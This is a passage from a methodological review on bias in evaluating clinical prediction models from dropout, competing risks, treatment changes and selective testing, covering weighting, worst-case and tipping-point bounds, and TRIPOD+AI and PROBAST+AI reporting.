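If the symptom is unrelated to the marker among patients with the same outcome, every score returns to its true value. The symptom can be used in the weights, which only have to account for who left, but it can't be a predictor in the model because a doctor wouldn't know about it at the index date. A team planning a trial may therefore improve the evaluation more by adding a short symptom questionnaire at each visit than by using a more elaborate statistical method.

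### Why both training and test data need weights

Take a model that uses only the marker, in version A. Among completers, 12.2% of marker-positive patients have the event, compared with 15.1% in the target population. The O/E ratio depends on where the team uses weights:

| | Test without weights | Test with weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained without weights | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Trained with weights | 0.82 | 1.00 |

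The weighted test shows how each model would perform in the target population. Without weights, the model that underestimates risk passes the test, while the model that estimates it correctly fails. A team that corrects its training data but tests on unweighted data from patients who completed the trial could easily conclude that the correction made the model worse.

Randomly splitting the completers into training and test sets can detect overfitting but not bias from dropout, because both sets are missing the same kinds of patient. In version B, a model trained on one half would look well calibrated on the other, and cross-validation only repeats this comparison.

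### When leaving depends on the outcome

A team can't tell from its records that it is in version B, which has 600 events, because a cohort with about 446 events, in which leaving depended only on age and the marker, would produce the same completers and leavers. More generally, the statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 that different relationships between leaving and the event can generate identical data.

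Statisticians have long worked on training models when leaving depends on the outcome, but they have paid much less attention to scoring those models. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate survival models, finds no broadly accepted score that stays unbiased in this situation. In most papers on the problem, researchers therefore test their methods on synthetic data. In others, they claim the best results yet on real data in which they believe leaving is related to the outcome, but they use scores that rely on the two being unrelated.

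*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) proposes a new Brier score for this situation. It links the time of the event to the time of leaving with a copula, a function that specifies how strongly the two are related. The analyst uses the copula to estimate when each patient who left would have had the event, then scores the model against those times. Komiyama and Matsuda object that this measures error against estimated times instead of real ones, and that the data generally can't show which copula is right. Both objections are sound, but a stated assumption about the link is easier to criticise than the usual unstated assumption that no link exists.

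Komiyama and Matsuda make no assumption about the link and work out which rankings of models the data alone can support. They compared these with the rankings from ordinary weights in three real datasets. The data alone supported the weighted ranking only for mortgage prepayments, where few records were incomplete. The weighted rankings in the other two datasets may still be correct, but they depend on the assumption about leaving. So when many patients leave, a small difference between two weighted scores is weak evidence that one model is better.

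### Death from another cause

Treating deaths from other causes as ordinary dropout overstates the risk of the event. Suppose 40 of 100 patients die of other causes in the first year, and 12 of the remaining 60 then have a stroke. A Kaplan–Meier calculation that treats the deaths as dropout gives a stroke risk of 12/60, or 20%, but only 12 of the original 100 patients, or 12%, have a stroke.

Ramspek, Teece and colleagues (2021) show how much this can matter in *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation*. They tested the Kidney Failure Risk Equation on 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease. Within five years, 2,764 developed kidney failure and 3,357 died without it. Nobody was lost to follow-up, but the study ended before many patients had completed five years.

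When the team treated deaths as departures, the calibration of the five-year predictions looked excellent. But the team was repeating an error that the equation's developers had made when they fitted it. The Kaplan–Meier estimates for kidney failure, death and neither added up to 120%, so they can't all describe the same patients. When the team counted deaths properly, the O/E ratio was 0.76. In the tenth of patients with the highest predictions, the average predicted risk was 81%, but only 58% developed kidney failure. At two years, when fewer patients had died, the ratio was 0.94.

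The cumulative incidence function gives the correct observed risk. At each event time, it multiplies the proportion of patients still alive and event-free by the share of them who have the event then. In the small stroke example, the risk is 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%.

For a classifier, a patient who dies of another cause before the horizon has a known outcome of "no event" and needs a weight of 1/G(time of death | X). G must describe only leaving, because if the team counts deaths as departures when it estimates G, the weights will again represent a population in which nobody dies of anything else. Gonzalez Ginestet, Kotalik and colleagues (2021), in *Stacked inverse probability of censoring weighted bagging*, use weights to make any classifier handle both leaving and competing events, and score it with a weighted AUC.

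Ramspek and colleagues accept that it is occasionally useful to know what the risk of kidney failure would be if no one died of other causes, but this isn't usually what a patient or a dialysis unit wants to know.

### Patients who change treatment but stay in the study

For patients who stop or switch treatment but keep attending, the right analysis depends on what the model should predict. If it should predict what happens to patients who start a treatment and then receive ordinary care, the team keeps everyone in the analysis and uses the observed outcomes. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls these risks "under current care" and warns against using them to decide who needs treatment. The paper's example is QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. QRISK3's developers ignored statins that patients started during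 follow-up.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have an untreated ten-year risk of 12%, and 600 of them start a statin soon after the index date, which reduces their risk to 8%. There will be 48 events in each group, for an overall risk of 9.6%. If doctors prescribe statins only when this overall risk is above 10%, they will withhold the drug from all 1,000, even though the risk was below 10% only because most of them took it.

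A model used to decide whether to prescribe a drug has to predict the patient's risk without it. One way is to treat patients as leaving the study when they start the drug, and to give more weight to similar patients who have not started it. *Prediction meets causal inference* explains that the weights have to account for whatever influenced the prescription, such as repeated blood tests. The method assumes that, among patients with the same measurements, those who start the drug would have had the same untreated risk as those who don't.

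*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* tested a related method by simulation, with weights for whether each patient received treatment. Weighting alone did not improve calibration, but weighting and then excluding the treated patients gave the correct result. The method failed when doctors treated everyone above a strict risk threshold, since that left no untreated high-risk patients to weight. It also failed to correct the C-index when an unrecorded factor affected both treatment and outcome. Limiting the largest weights made the C-index more precise but less accurate.

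If some patients also leave early, the team needs weights for both treatment and dropout. *Evaluating performance in time-to-event data*, a guide to the R package ipeval, shows how to combine these weights so that the sample represents patients who all receive the treatment of interest and stay under observation.

The weights have to be updated when prescribing habits change. *Survival Analysis with Limited Overlap and Censoring Distribution Shift* gives the example of preventive surgery for people at high genetic risk of cancer. The surgery ends the period in which a team could observe whether the cancer develops, so when a new policy changes who gets the operation, weights from older records no longer fit newer patients.

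## Estimating the bias that remains

Weighting and imputation correct a score only if the team has recorded whatever made patients enter or leave the data. In version B of the invented cohort, where leaving also depends on the outcome, half of the 2,000 older patients stay and 12% of those who stay have the event. The risk among all older patients is

P(event) = P(event | stayed) × P(stayed) + P(event | left) × P(left) = 0.12 × 0.5 + ? × 0.5.

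The missing number is 0.28, but any value from 0 to 1 would produce exactly the same records.

Collecting more patients doesn't reduce this bias. Komiyama and Matsuda simulated studies in which dropout was related to the event, and scored a model with ordinary censoring weights. The error in the Brier score, averaged over follow-up, was almost the same with 250 patients as with 1,000, but the larger sample narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value. In the worst scenario, the 95% interval contained the true score in 64% of the studies with 250 patients and 12% of those with 1,000.

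A team can still calculate how wrong its scores could be.

### Worst-case bounds

The safest calculation assumes nothing about the leavers' outcomes. Version B has 300 observed events and 1,800 leavers, so the event rate is between 3% (300/10,000), if no leaver had the event, and 21% (2,100/10,000), if all of them did.

For other scores, the worst case depends on which leavers have the event. The correct model's AUC is lowest if only the younger marker-negative leavers, whom it ranks last, have the event. It is highest if all the older leavers have the event and none of the younger ones do.

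| Score of the correct model | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Truth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Event rate | 3.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| AUC | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.807 |
| O/E ratio | 0.50 | 3.50 | 1.0 |
| Brier score | 0.033 | 0.168 | 0.049 |

Without assumptions, the team can't rule out that the model ranks patients worse than guessing would. The bounds are this wide because they allow implausible cases. The lowest AUC, for example, occurs when all 634 younger marker-negative patients who left the trial have the event, although only 1.6% of similar patients who completed it did.

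Rare events make the problem worse. Komiyama and Matsuda show that a patient who leaves before the horizon with predicted risk *p* adds |1 − 2*p*| to the width of the bounds on the total squared error. A prediction of 50% adds nothing, since the squared error is 0.25 whether or not the event occurs, while a prediction of 1.6% adds 0.97. In their simulations, the true score was about 0.153, and the bounds were about 0.02 wide when 10% of patients left before the horizon, 0.07 wide at 30% and 0.12 to 0.14 wide at 50%.

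Bounds on the difference between two models can be much narrower, because each participant who dropped out has the same outcome whichever model the team tests. In Komiyama and Matsuda's three real datasets, these bounds were 8% to 20% as wide as those obtained by treating the two models separately. A team choosing between models should therefore bound the difference directly.

### Finding the tipping point

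In a tipping-point analysis, the team varies an assumption about the leavers until a conclusion changes. Suppose older leavers had *k* times the risk of older completers. The 1,000 older completers had 120 events, so the 1,000 older leavers would have had 120*k*. Younger patients had 180 observed events, plus about 20 among leavers if younger leavers had the same risk as younger completers. The total is about 320 + 120*k* events.

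To calculate the other scores for a given *k*, the team can assume that leavers resemble completers of the same age and outcome. Older completers with the event then get a weight of 1 + *k*, and those without it get (1,880 − 120*k*)/880. At *k* = 1 both weights are 2, the ordinary censoring weight. At *k* = 2.33 they are 3.33 and 1.82. The expected number of events stays at 600, because the team knows the model's prediction for every leaver.

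| *k* | Event rate | AUC | PPV at 10% | O/E ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.4% | 0.751 | 17.9% | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 5.0% | 0.776 | 22.0% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.796 | 26.0% | 0.93 |
| 2.33 (truth) | 6.0% | 0.807 | 28.6% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.826 | 33.6% | 1.13 |

If a hospital requires an AUC of at least 0.78, the tipping point is about *k* = 1.6. For calibration, the tipping point is 2.33, because the model appears to overestimate risk at lower values of *k* and underestimate it at higher ones. Some conclusions have no tipping point. The correct model has a higher AUC than the marker alone for any *k* from 0.1 upwards, so the team can choose between those two models without knowing what happened to the leavers.

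The younger leavers matter much less here. Doubling their risk adds only 20 events, or 0.2 percentage points to the event rate.

Multiplying risks breaks down in high-risk groups, because a group with a 40% risk can't have three times that. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, multiply the odds instead. If completers with certain predictors have risk *p*, leavers with the same predictors have risk

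e^η *p* / (1 − *p* + e^η *p*),

where η = 0 means that the two groups have the same risk. The team uses observed outcomes for completers and these adjusted risks for leavers. In version B, the correct multiplier e^η is 2.85 for older patients with either marker result, whereas the ratio of risks is 2.1 for marker-positive patients and 2.6 for marker-negative ones. The odds version is therefore better when the analysis uses many predictors, though *k* is easier to explain to a clinician.

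A third option is to limit the difference in risk, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does for people with the same recorded characteristics. For older patients in version B, the difference is 16 percentage points.

### Choosing a defensible range

The analysis is only as reliable as the range chosen for *k*, and a team should set that range before it sees which values make its model look better.

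An event rate from outside the study is the most useful guide. If the five-year rate in a registry of similar patients is between 5.0% and 6.5%, solving 320 + 120*k* for those rates gives a *k* of 1.5 to 2.75. The correct model's AUC is then between 0.776 and 0.819, and its O/E ratio between 0.83 and 1.08. These estimates depend on the registry patients being comparable to those in the trial. People who join trials are often healthier than others with the same diagnosis, so the registry rate may be too high for them, which would make the patients who left the trial look sicker than they were.

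Steingrimsson and colleagues apply this approach to a study of heart surgery in which 1,319 of 2,099 eligible patients declined to be randomized. They built a model of ten-year mortality from patients who had surgery outside the trial, then estimated its Brier score in the randomized patients who had surgery, treating those patients' outcomes as unknown. The death rate outside the trial was 18.6%, so they considered rates from half to double that. The estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Part of this spread comes from the event rate, because predicting the true rate for everyone would score 0.08 at the lowest rate and 0.23 at the highest. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) similarly uses a known event rate to estimate a model's sensitivity in a new population.

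The team can also trace some of the leavers. Suppose it traces a random 100 of the 1,000 older leavers and finds that 28 had the event. The estimate of *k* is then 28%/12%, or 2.33, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 3.1 if we ignore the uncertainty in the completers' risk. This would narrow the AUC to between about 0.78 and 0.83, provided that the leavers who answer the telephone resemble those who don't.

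When neither source is available, researchers can borrow a range from work on treatment trials. *LOST to follow-up Information in Trials (LOST-IT)*, a protocol for reviewing such trials, defines the ratio of the event rate in lost patients to the rate in followed patients, which is the same as *k*. *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* varied *k* from 1 to 3 in 91 trials. Between 2% and 16% of the trials lost statistical significance, compared with 33% under the worst-case assumption. This range is a convention and was not derived from the outcomes of patients who left. It also excludes values of *k* below 1, which occur when healthier patients leave.

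More elaborate methods still need an assumption of this kind. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* reports that its copula-based Brier score had 12% to 16% less estimation error than ordinary weights across 12 datasets with simulated dropout, but an analyst has to choose the copula, just as they have to choose *k*. *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status* (2024) proposes a way to estimate the AUC when the chance that a patient's disease status is known depends on whether they have the disease. In simulations with 5,000 patients, its average error was below 0.3%, while the worst competing method was up to 11% too low. Its error may be larger for real patients if they don't follow the model that generated the simulated ones.

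### A bound from partial knowledge of the population

A hospital that trains a model on its own patients usually has no individual records for the wider population. It may have census data on age and income, and published averages for many other characteristics. Liu and colleagues use this partial information to calculate an upper bound on a model's expected loss in the target population.

They divide the variables that affect selection into two sets. The team knows that the variables in U₁, such as age, affect selection, and has their full distribution in the target population. The variables in U₂ also affect selection, but the team has only their means and variances there. The bound is the average, over patients in the sample, of

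w × φ × loss.

The first factor is an ordinary weight for the known selection variables:

w = p(U₁) / p(U₁ | S = 1).

The second allows for the others:

φ = max over u₂ of p(X, Y | u₂, U₁, S = 1) / p(X, Y | U₁, S = 1).

For each combination of predictors X and outcome Y, φ is the ratio of its frequency in the U₂ group where it is most common to its frequency in the whole sample. The target population is a mixture of the U₂ groups, so no combination can be more frequent there than in the group where it is most common. The product is therefore an upper bound for any mixture.

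#### The bound in version B

Version B shows how cautious this is. Suppose the model uses only age and correctly assigns older patients a risk of 20% and younger patients a risk of 2.5%. Age is the known selection variable, and the other is the early symptom that made older patients more likely to leave. Older patients make up 20% of the population but 12.2% of completers, so their w is 1.64.

Among older completers, 60% of those with the symptom had the event, compared with 12% of the whole group, so φ is 5 for older patients with the event. Of those without the symptom, 93.3% did not have the event, compared with 88% of the whole group, so φ is 1.06 for older patients without the event. The symptom does not affect whether younger patients drop out, so their φ is 1.

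Weighting by age alone gives a Brier score of 0.042. The true score is 0.052 and the upper bound is 0.104. The bound is valid but twice the true score, because it combines the event rate of patients with the symptom and the non-event rate of patients without it, and no real group could have both.

#### Finding the other selection variables

The method requires specifying which variables belong in U₂. To choose them, Liu and colleagues look for weights that make the sample's averages match those of the population. They repeat this on 1,000 resampled datasets and keep the variables that consistently affect the weights. This search can only find recorded variables.

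The bound also assumes that selection is independent of the predictors and outcome among patients with the same U₁ and U₂. It further assumes common support, meaning that every kind of patient in the target population has some chance of appearing in the sample.

#### Results

Liu and colleagues tested the bound on synthetic data and on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American research programme, where they simulated selection by factors such as income and insurance. They counted a bound as valid if it was not meaningfully below the true loss. With a complex selection rule, the results were:

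| Data | Valid bounds | Best competing method | Average excess over the true log loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic | 90% | 50% | 0.06 |
| All of Us | 97% | 82% | 0.06 |

Log loss is a penalty that grows steeply when a model is confident and wrong. In 95% of the All of Us tests, the bound exceeded the true loss by at most 0.17. With a simpler selection rule, 91% of the bounds were valid, compared with 80% for the best alternative.

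The comparison favours the bound because the competing methods are designed to estimate the loss rather than exceed it. In All of Us, their estimates were too low by only about 0.01 on average. The tests also included only tasks where selection had raised the log loss by at least 0.03, so they don't show how often the bound would raise a false alarm about a model that selection had hardly affected.

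To test the bound on real selection, Liu and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-IV, which contains over 200,000 patients from one Boston hospital, and used All of Us as the target. For hypertension and type 2 diabetes, they report that the bound closely matched the true increase in loss, while the other methods gave much smaller increases. They could not check a third task, death within eight hours, because the true increase in All of Us was unknown. Two tasks are too few to establish how reliable the bound is in practice, and All of Us participants are themselves a selected group.

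#### When an assumption fails

A lack of common support is the most dangerous failure because it can make the bound too low. It is more likely with small samples and strong selection, since rare kinds of patient may be missing by chance. Liu and colleagues suggest checking the design effect, which measures how much information is lost to uneven weights. It averaged 50 or more in synthetic samples of 1,000, so those samples carried about as much information as 20 equally weighted patients.

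If an unrecorded factor affects both selection and the outcome, the first assumption fails and the bound can also be too low. In version B, this would happen if nobody had recorded the symptom. The method doesn't replace a tipping-point analysis in that situation. It also had trouble with continuous variables, whose distributions are hard to estimate. It applies to average losses such as the Brier score, so it doesn't bound the AUC.

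### When doctors decide whose outcome is known

Patients can also lack an outcome because nobody tested them, a problem called selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the person deciding, such as a judge granting bail, may see information that the algorithm lacks. The recorded data then give only a range for the algorithm's performance.

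In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) study this in acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm it by cardiac catheterization, passing a tube into the heart's arteries. They choose patients for this procedure based on the electrocardiogram (ECG), symptoms and blood tests, but an ECG model has only the ECG as input.

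Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 100 of them have a form of the disease that doesn't show on an ECG. Doctors test 90 of those 100 because of their symptoms, and only 90 of the other 900. Half of the tested patients have the disease, compared with 10 of the 820 untested ones, or 1.2%. Suppose doctors also test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs, whatever their symptoms. If 40% of these patients have the disease, the rate is 40% among both the tested and the untested. A model trained on tested patients learns that a normal ECG means higher risk than an abnormal one (50% against 40%), but among untested patients a normal ECG means much lower risk (1.2% against 40%).

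#### What the ECG models learned

Schubert and colleagues used records from an American emergency department. They included 2,437 visits that led to catheterization within ten days and 65,854 that led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. They trained three ECG models on the catheterized patients to predict revascularization (a stent or bypass operation). For the untested patients, they used major cardiac events within 30 days as a substitute outcome.

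They also trained models on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had their coronary arteries examined, using a different diagnosis as the target each time. They then applied these models to the American patients:

| What the model learned to predict | AUC for revascularization, catheterized patients | AUC for cardiac events, untested patients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revascularization (three models) | 0.740–0.770 | 0.381–0.478 |
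| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a typical ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |

The three models with the best scores in tested patients ranked untested patients worse than guessing. The models trained on heart attacks still worked in untested patients. In unstable angina, the heart is short of blood but has no measurable damage, and the ECG is often normal. The model for unstable angina ranked untested patients backwards, with cardiac events in 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of its scores and 5.7% of those in the highest tenth.

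Schubert and colleagues conclude that a model can recover a useful ranking if its inputs contain signs of its target. The pattern of results mostly supports this, but the NSTEMI model still performed well even though NSTEMI can also occur with a normal ECG.

In their simulation, when 70% of cases were undetectable from the model's input and testing was highly selective, the AUC in untested patients was 0.378. Weights based on the model's own input left the AUC unchanged. Weights based on the true testing probabilities, which also depended on clinical signs absent from that input, raised it to 0.638. Training only on the detectable form of the disease also gave an AUC of 0.638, but less accurate risks for the disease as a whole.

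The evidence from real patients is less clear because the two columns of the table use different outcomes. A cardiac event can have causes other than a missed coronary syndrome, and doctors may avoid catheterizing patients who are too ill for the procedure. Among catheterized patients, the unstable angina model had an AUC of 0.402 for cardiac events. Some of its reversal therefore comes from the change of outcome, and the drop from 0.402 to 0.310 is a better guide to the difference between tested and untested patients.

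#### How this compares with early leaving

Untested patients and patients who leave a study early present the same mathematical problem, because their outcomes are missing for reasons that may be related to those outcomes. But the bias often runs in opposite directions. Doctors test the patients they worry about, so untested patients tend to have a lower risk than tested patients with the same ECG, and *k* is below 1. For patients who leave a study because they are becoming ill, *k* is above 1.

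The amount of missing data also differs. Outcomes are missing for 18% of patients in version B and for 96% of the American emergency visits. For the American visits, worst-case bounds would put the share of patients who needed revascularization anywhere from 1% to 98%.

Hospital records often contain the reasons for testing, such as symptoms or blood results, and a team can use them to calculate its weights. The reasons a patient stops attending a trial are rarely recorded. The hospital may also learn later that an untested patient had a heart attack or died. A trial team can get similar information about patients who drop out only if it arranges access to death registers or hospital records, preferably with consent obtained at enrolment.

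## Checking and reporting who was left out

Readers of a published evaluation rarely have the patient records, so they can't recalculate its weights or bounds, but they can still learn a lot from the counts in the paper.

### Following the counts

It helps to write down the target population, index date, event and time horizon before looking at the results. If a paper doesn't specify these, the reader can infer them from the recommended use. For example, if a paper recommends a model for routine screening, the target population is everyone the clinic would screen, regardless of who was in the test set.

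The next step is to find the number of patients at each stage, from eligibility to the final test, and subtract to get the losses. These numbers are often scattered across reports. When a team reuses data from a trial, the number enrolled may appear only in the original trial report. Some losses are hidden in the eligibility criteria. The Alzheimer's study kept fewer than a tenth of the people with the diagnosis because it required ten years of earlier records and four controls per case.

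For each loss, the reader asks whether it could depend on the predictors, on the outcome, or on both:

| Example of a loss | Depends on | What still applies to the target population |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory loses a random batch of samples | Neither | All scores, with less precision |
| A clinic sees mainly older patients, and the model uses age | Predictors | Calibration, if the model is right for each kind of patient |
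| Investigators keep a random tenth of patients without the event | Outcome | AUC, sensitivity and specificity |
| Investigators match controls on age, or patients of any age leave because they are becoming ill | Both | No score is safe without a correction |

If the paper gives no reason for a loss, it's prudent to assume that the loss belongs in the last row.

### Signs of matching

Authors usually mention matching in the methods but may leave it out of the abstract and tables. The quickest check is the event rate, which is 50% with one control per case, 25% with three, 20% with four and 9% with ten. A rate of exactly 20% for a disease that affects one person in a hundred almost certainly comes from the study design.

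Readers can next check the table of patient characteristics. If a paper reports the same mean age for patients with and without a disease of old age, the investigators probably matched the two groups on age.

Age may also be missing from the final model. *A Systematic Review and Critical Assessment of Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Tools*, which reviews models that include genetic scores, reports that doubts about the choice of predictors arose mainly because important ones, such as age, were missing. Matching could explain their absence, and the methods section should show whether it does.

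A missing calibration result fits the same pattern, since calibration in a matched sample looks very poor without weights. But it is weak evidence, because many papers omit calibration. In *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022) reviewed 62 oncology papers and found no assessment of calibration during model development in 51 of them.

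Each sign can occur without matching. A 50% event rate may mean that the event is common, as remission was among patients who completed depression treatment. Ages may be equal because the study recruited within a narrow age band. Developers also discard patients without the event, or duplicate those with it, to give an algorithm balanced classes. If they do this at random and only in the training data, it doesn't affect the test scores, although the predicted risks will be too high until someone recalibrates the model. An artificial event rate and equal ages together are much stronger evidence of matching than either alone.

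### Signs that early leavers are missing

The wording of the eligibility criteria often shows whether inclusion depended on what happened after the index date. It did if the criteria include phrases such as "complete follow-up required", "patients with available outcome data" or "at least five years of records".

Another sign that patients were left out is when the training and test sets together contain fewer patients than were enrolled. For the model of remission on citalopram, the two sets total 1,949 patients, while the trial enrolled 4,041.

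Readers should also look for the median length of follow-up and a table comparing patients who dropped out with those who completed the study. If both are missing and the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome at five years, readers cannot tell how patients followed for only three years were counted. A study of health records that reports no losses also deserves suspicion, because the data-processing code may have recorded "no event" for everyone whose records stopped.

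Even a comparison table that shows no differences doesn't prove that the losses were harmless.

### What authors should report

TRIPOD+AI is the current reporting checklist for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 main items, some of them divided, for a total of 52. These bear most directly on selection:

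| Item | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 3b | The target population and the model's intended purpose |
| 5a | The data sources, the reasons for using them and how representative they are |
| 5b | The dates of recruitment and the end of follow-up |
| 6b | The eligibility criteria |
| 11 | How they handled missing data, and the reasons for omitting any |
| 20a | The flow of participants, the numbers with and without the outcome, and follow-up time |
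| 20b | Participants' characteristics, including treatments and the amount of missing data |
| 20c | How the test data compare with the development data on important predictors and the outcome |
| 21 | The number of participants and events in each analysis |
| 26 | Limitations, such as a non-representative sample, and their effects on bias |

*TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) gives more detail. Under item 11, authors should say whether they omitted people because of missing values, and why. Under item 12e, on performance measures, they should explain how they handled censoring and competing risks. Item 13 covers class balancing, including any later recalibration.

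No item in the checklist mentions matching or the sampling of controls. A careful author would describe the matching under 5a or 6b, but could complete every item without giving the number of eligible controls in each matching group, which readers need to calculate weights. The checklist also has no item for comparing participants who dropped out with those who completed the trial. Item 20b covers differences between demographic groups, and 20c covers differences between datasets.

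For diagnostic models, authors should also consult STARD-AI. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added 18 new or modified items to the 2015 version. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes the eligibility criteria in the order the team applied them (item 7), whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series (item 10), and how the team handled missing results (item 20). Authors also state whether the data reflect the disease distribution expected in the intended population (item 28). This item is more direct than anything in TRIPOD+AI, because a team with an artificial 50% event rate would have to disclose it.

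### What assessors should judge

A study can be reported completely and still be badly biased. Collins and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising quality, and refer readers to PROBAST and its successor, PROBAST+AI, for that.

Moons and colleagues divide PROBAST+AI into two parts, one for judging the quality of a model's development and one for judging the risk of bias in its evaluation. This separation is useful for matched studies because matching may affect only one of the two. Training on matched patients may produce a poor model, but its score may still be trustworthy if it was tested on an ordinary cohort. If the model was trained on a cohort and only the test patients were matched, the model may be good and its score misleading.

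The part on evaluation has 18 questions, which assessors answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no", "no information" or, for some, "not applicable". Five of them concern selection:

- 1.1: whether the data sources were appropriate
- 1.2: whether the study design was appropriate
- 1.3: whether the inclusions and exclusions produced a representative dataset
- 4.3: whether the analysts handled participants with missing or censored data appropriately
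- 4.4: whether the team tested the model on data without any correction for class imbalance.

In the 2019 version of PROBAST, question 4.3 was whether the analysis included all enrolled participants, and question 4.6 was whether it accounted for complexities such as censoring, competing risks and the sampling of controls. PROBAST+AI has no separate question for either. An assessor can still record unweighted matching under PROBAST+AI's questions 1.2 or 1.3, and the exclusion of participants who dropped out under 1.3 or 4.3, but has to know to look for these problems. Moons and colleagues recommend the 2019 explanatory document as background, and anyone assessing a matched study would benefit from keeping the old question 4.6 in mind.

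#### How much loss is too much

The PROBAST+AI questions set no limit on the share of patients a study can lose, which is defensible because the bias also depends on who leaves. Suppose a fraction *f* of patients leave, and their event rate is *k* times that of the completers. Then

true event rate = completers' event rate × (1 − *f* + *fk*).

If *k* is 3, the true rate is 1.10 times the completers' rate when 5% of participants leave and 1.40 times when 20% leave. A reader can try several values of *k* to see whether the paper's conclusion about calibration still holds.

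It also helps to compare the number of patients who dropped out with the number of observed events. In a study of 10,000 patients with 50 observed events, even a 5% loss leaves 500 outcomes unknown, ten times the number of events.

Assessors also have to decide how much one bad answer should count. Moons and colleagues say that a "no" does not automatically put a whole domain, such as participants or analysis, at high risk of bias. But *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* rated a domain as high risk if any answer was "no" or "probably no". Two teams could therefore give the same answers but reach different ratings, so the individual answers are worth reading.

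Poor reporting also makes bias harder to assess. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older PROBAST, partly because many of the studies it reviewed lacked the details that PROBAST+AI requires. It argued that a full assessment would mostly have recorded underreporting rather than demonstrated bias. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the bias ratings, but readers still can't rely on a model's score when the study doesn't explain who was in the test.

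### How published studies compare with the guidance

Dhiman and colleagues reviewed 62 oncology papers published between January and early September 2019. The papers described the development of 152 machine-learning models, 37 of which the developers also tested on external data.

Lawrence, Bacila and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of bias in machine learning and statistical models to predict height*, examined more recent papers, all from 2022, on predicting the height or weight of fetuses and children. They included ordinary regression as well as machine learning, and assessed the development of 180 models. Both teams used the 2019 version of PROBAST. Here "no" includes "probably no":

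| Question about the developed models | Oncology: no | Oncology: no information | Growth: no | Growth: no information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Was the data source appropriate? | 12.5% | 11.8% | 44% | 10% |
| Were inclusions and exclusions appropriate? | 8.6% | 25.7% | 51% | 15% |
| Did the analysis include everyone enrolled? | 32.2% | 39.5% | 80% | 20% |
| Did the analysts handle missing data appropriately? | 46.1% | 38.2% | 74% | 19% |
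| Did they account for censoring, competing risks and control sampling? | 18.4% | 75.0% | 65% | 14% |

Most oncology models used a suitable data source, but the reviewers could confirm for only 28% that the analysis included everyone enrolled. In the growth review, the reviewers could not confirm this for any developed model. The problem therefore usually arises after the team has chosen its data source, when patients are lost between enrolment and analysis.

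Even among the 37 oncology models with an external test, 35 were described in too little detail to judge how the analysts had handled censoring, competing risks or control sampling. Among the 24 oncology papers that explained how they handled missing data, the most common method was to drop patients with incomplete records.

The difference between the two reviews does not show that practice worsened between 2019 and 2022, because the reviews covered different fields and different people made the judgements. Papers with many models also count more heavily, and one growth paper contributed 25. However, Lawrence and colleagues found similar results when they counted only the best-rated model from each paper.

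These percentages also don't show how many studies used matching without weights, because the 2019 question combines control sampling with censoring and competing risks. A "no" doesn't indicate the direction or size of the error. The overall ratings are even less informative, because 84% of the developed oncology models and all of the growth models were rated at high risk of bias, often for reasons unrelated to selection, such as too few patients.

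All of these papers appeared before TRIPOD+AI, so they can't show whether the new checklist has helped. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides an updated scoring system that reviewers can use to find out.

### Flow diagrams that show who left

One diagram would provide many of the missing answers. *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* suggests a diagram that starts with the source of the participants and then shows the effects of the eligibility criteria, follow-up and data availability. It can also give the numbers of participants with missing values and of events. The diagram is optional in TRIPOD+AI but is included in STARD-AI as item 24.

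Totals alone can hide the problem. Suppose a team studies version B of the invented cohort, in which older patients leave more often, especially those who will have the event. The team keeps only completers and then matches one control to each case on age, sex and medical history. Sex and medical history are unrelated to the marker and the event in this example, so only the matching on age affects the scores. A useful diagram would contain these numbers:

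| Stage | Patients | Observed events | Older patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eligible at the index date | 10,000 | – | 2,000 (20%) |
| Followed for five years | 8,200 | 300 | 1,000 (12%) |
| In the matched test set | 600 | 300 | 240 (40%) |

The last column shows that dropout removed half of the older patients and that matching then over-represented those who remained. A diagram with only the first two columns would show large losses but not how they changed the age distribution. Authors could add a column for each strong predictor.

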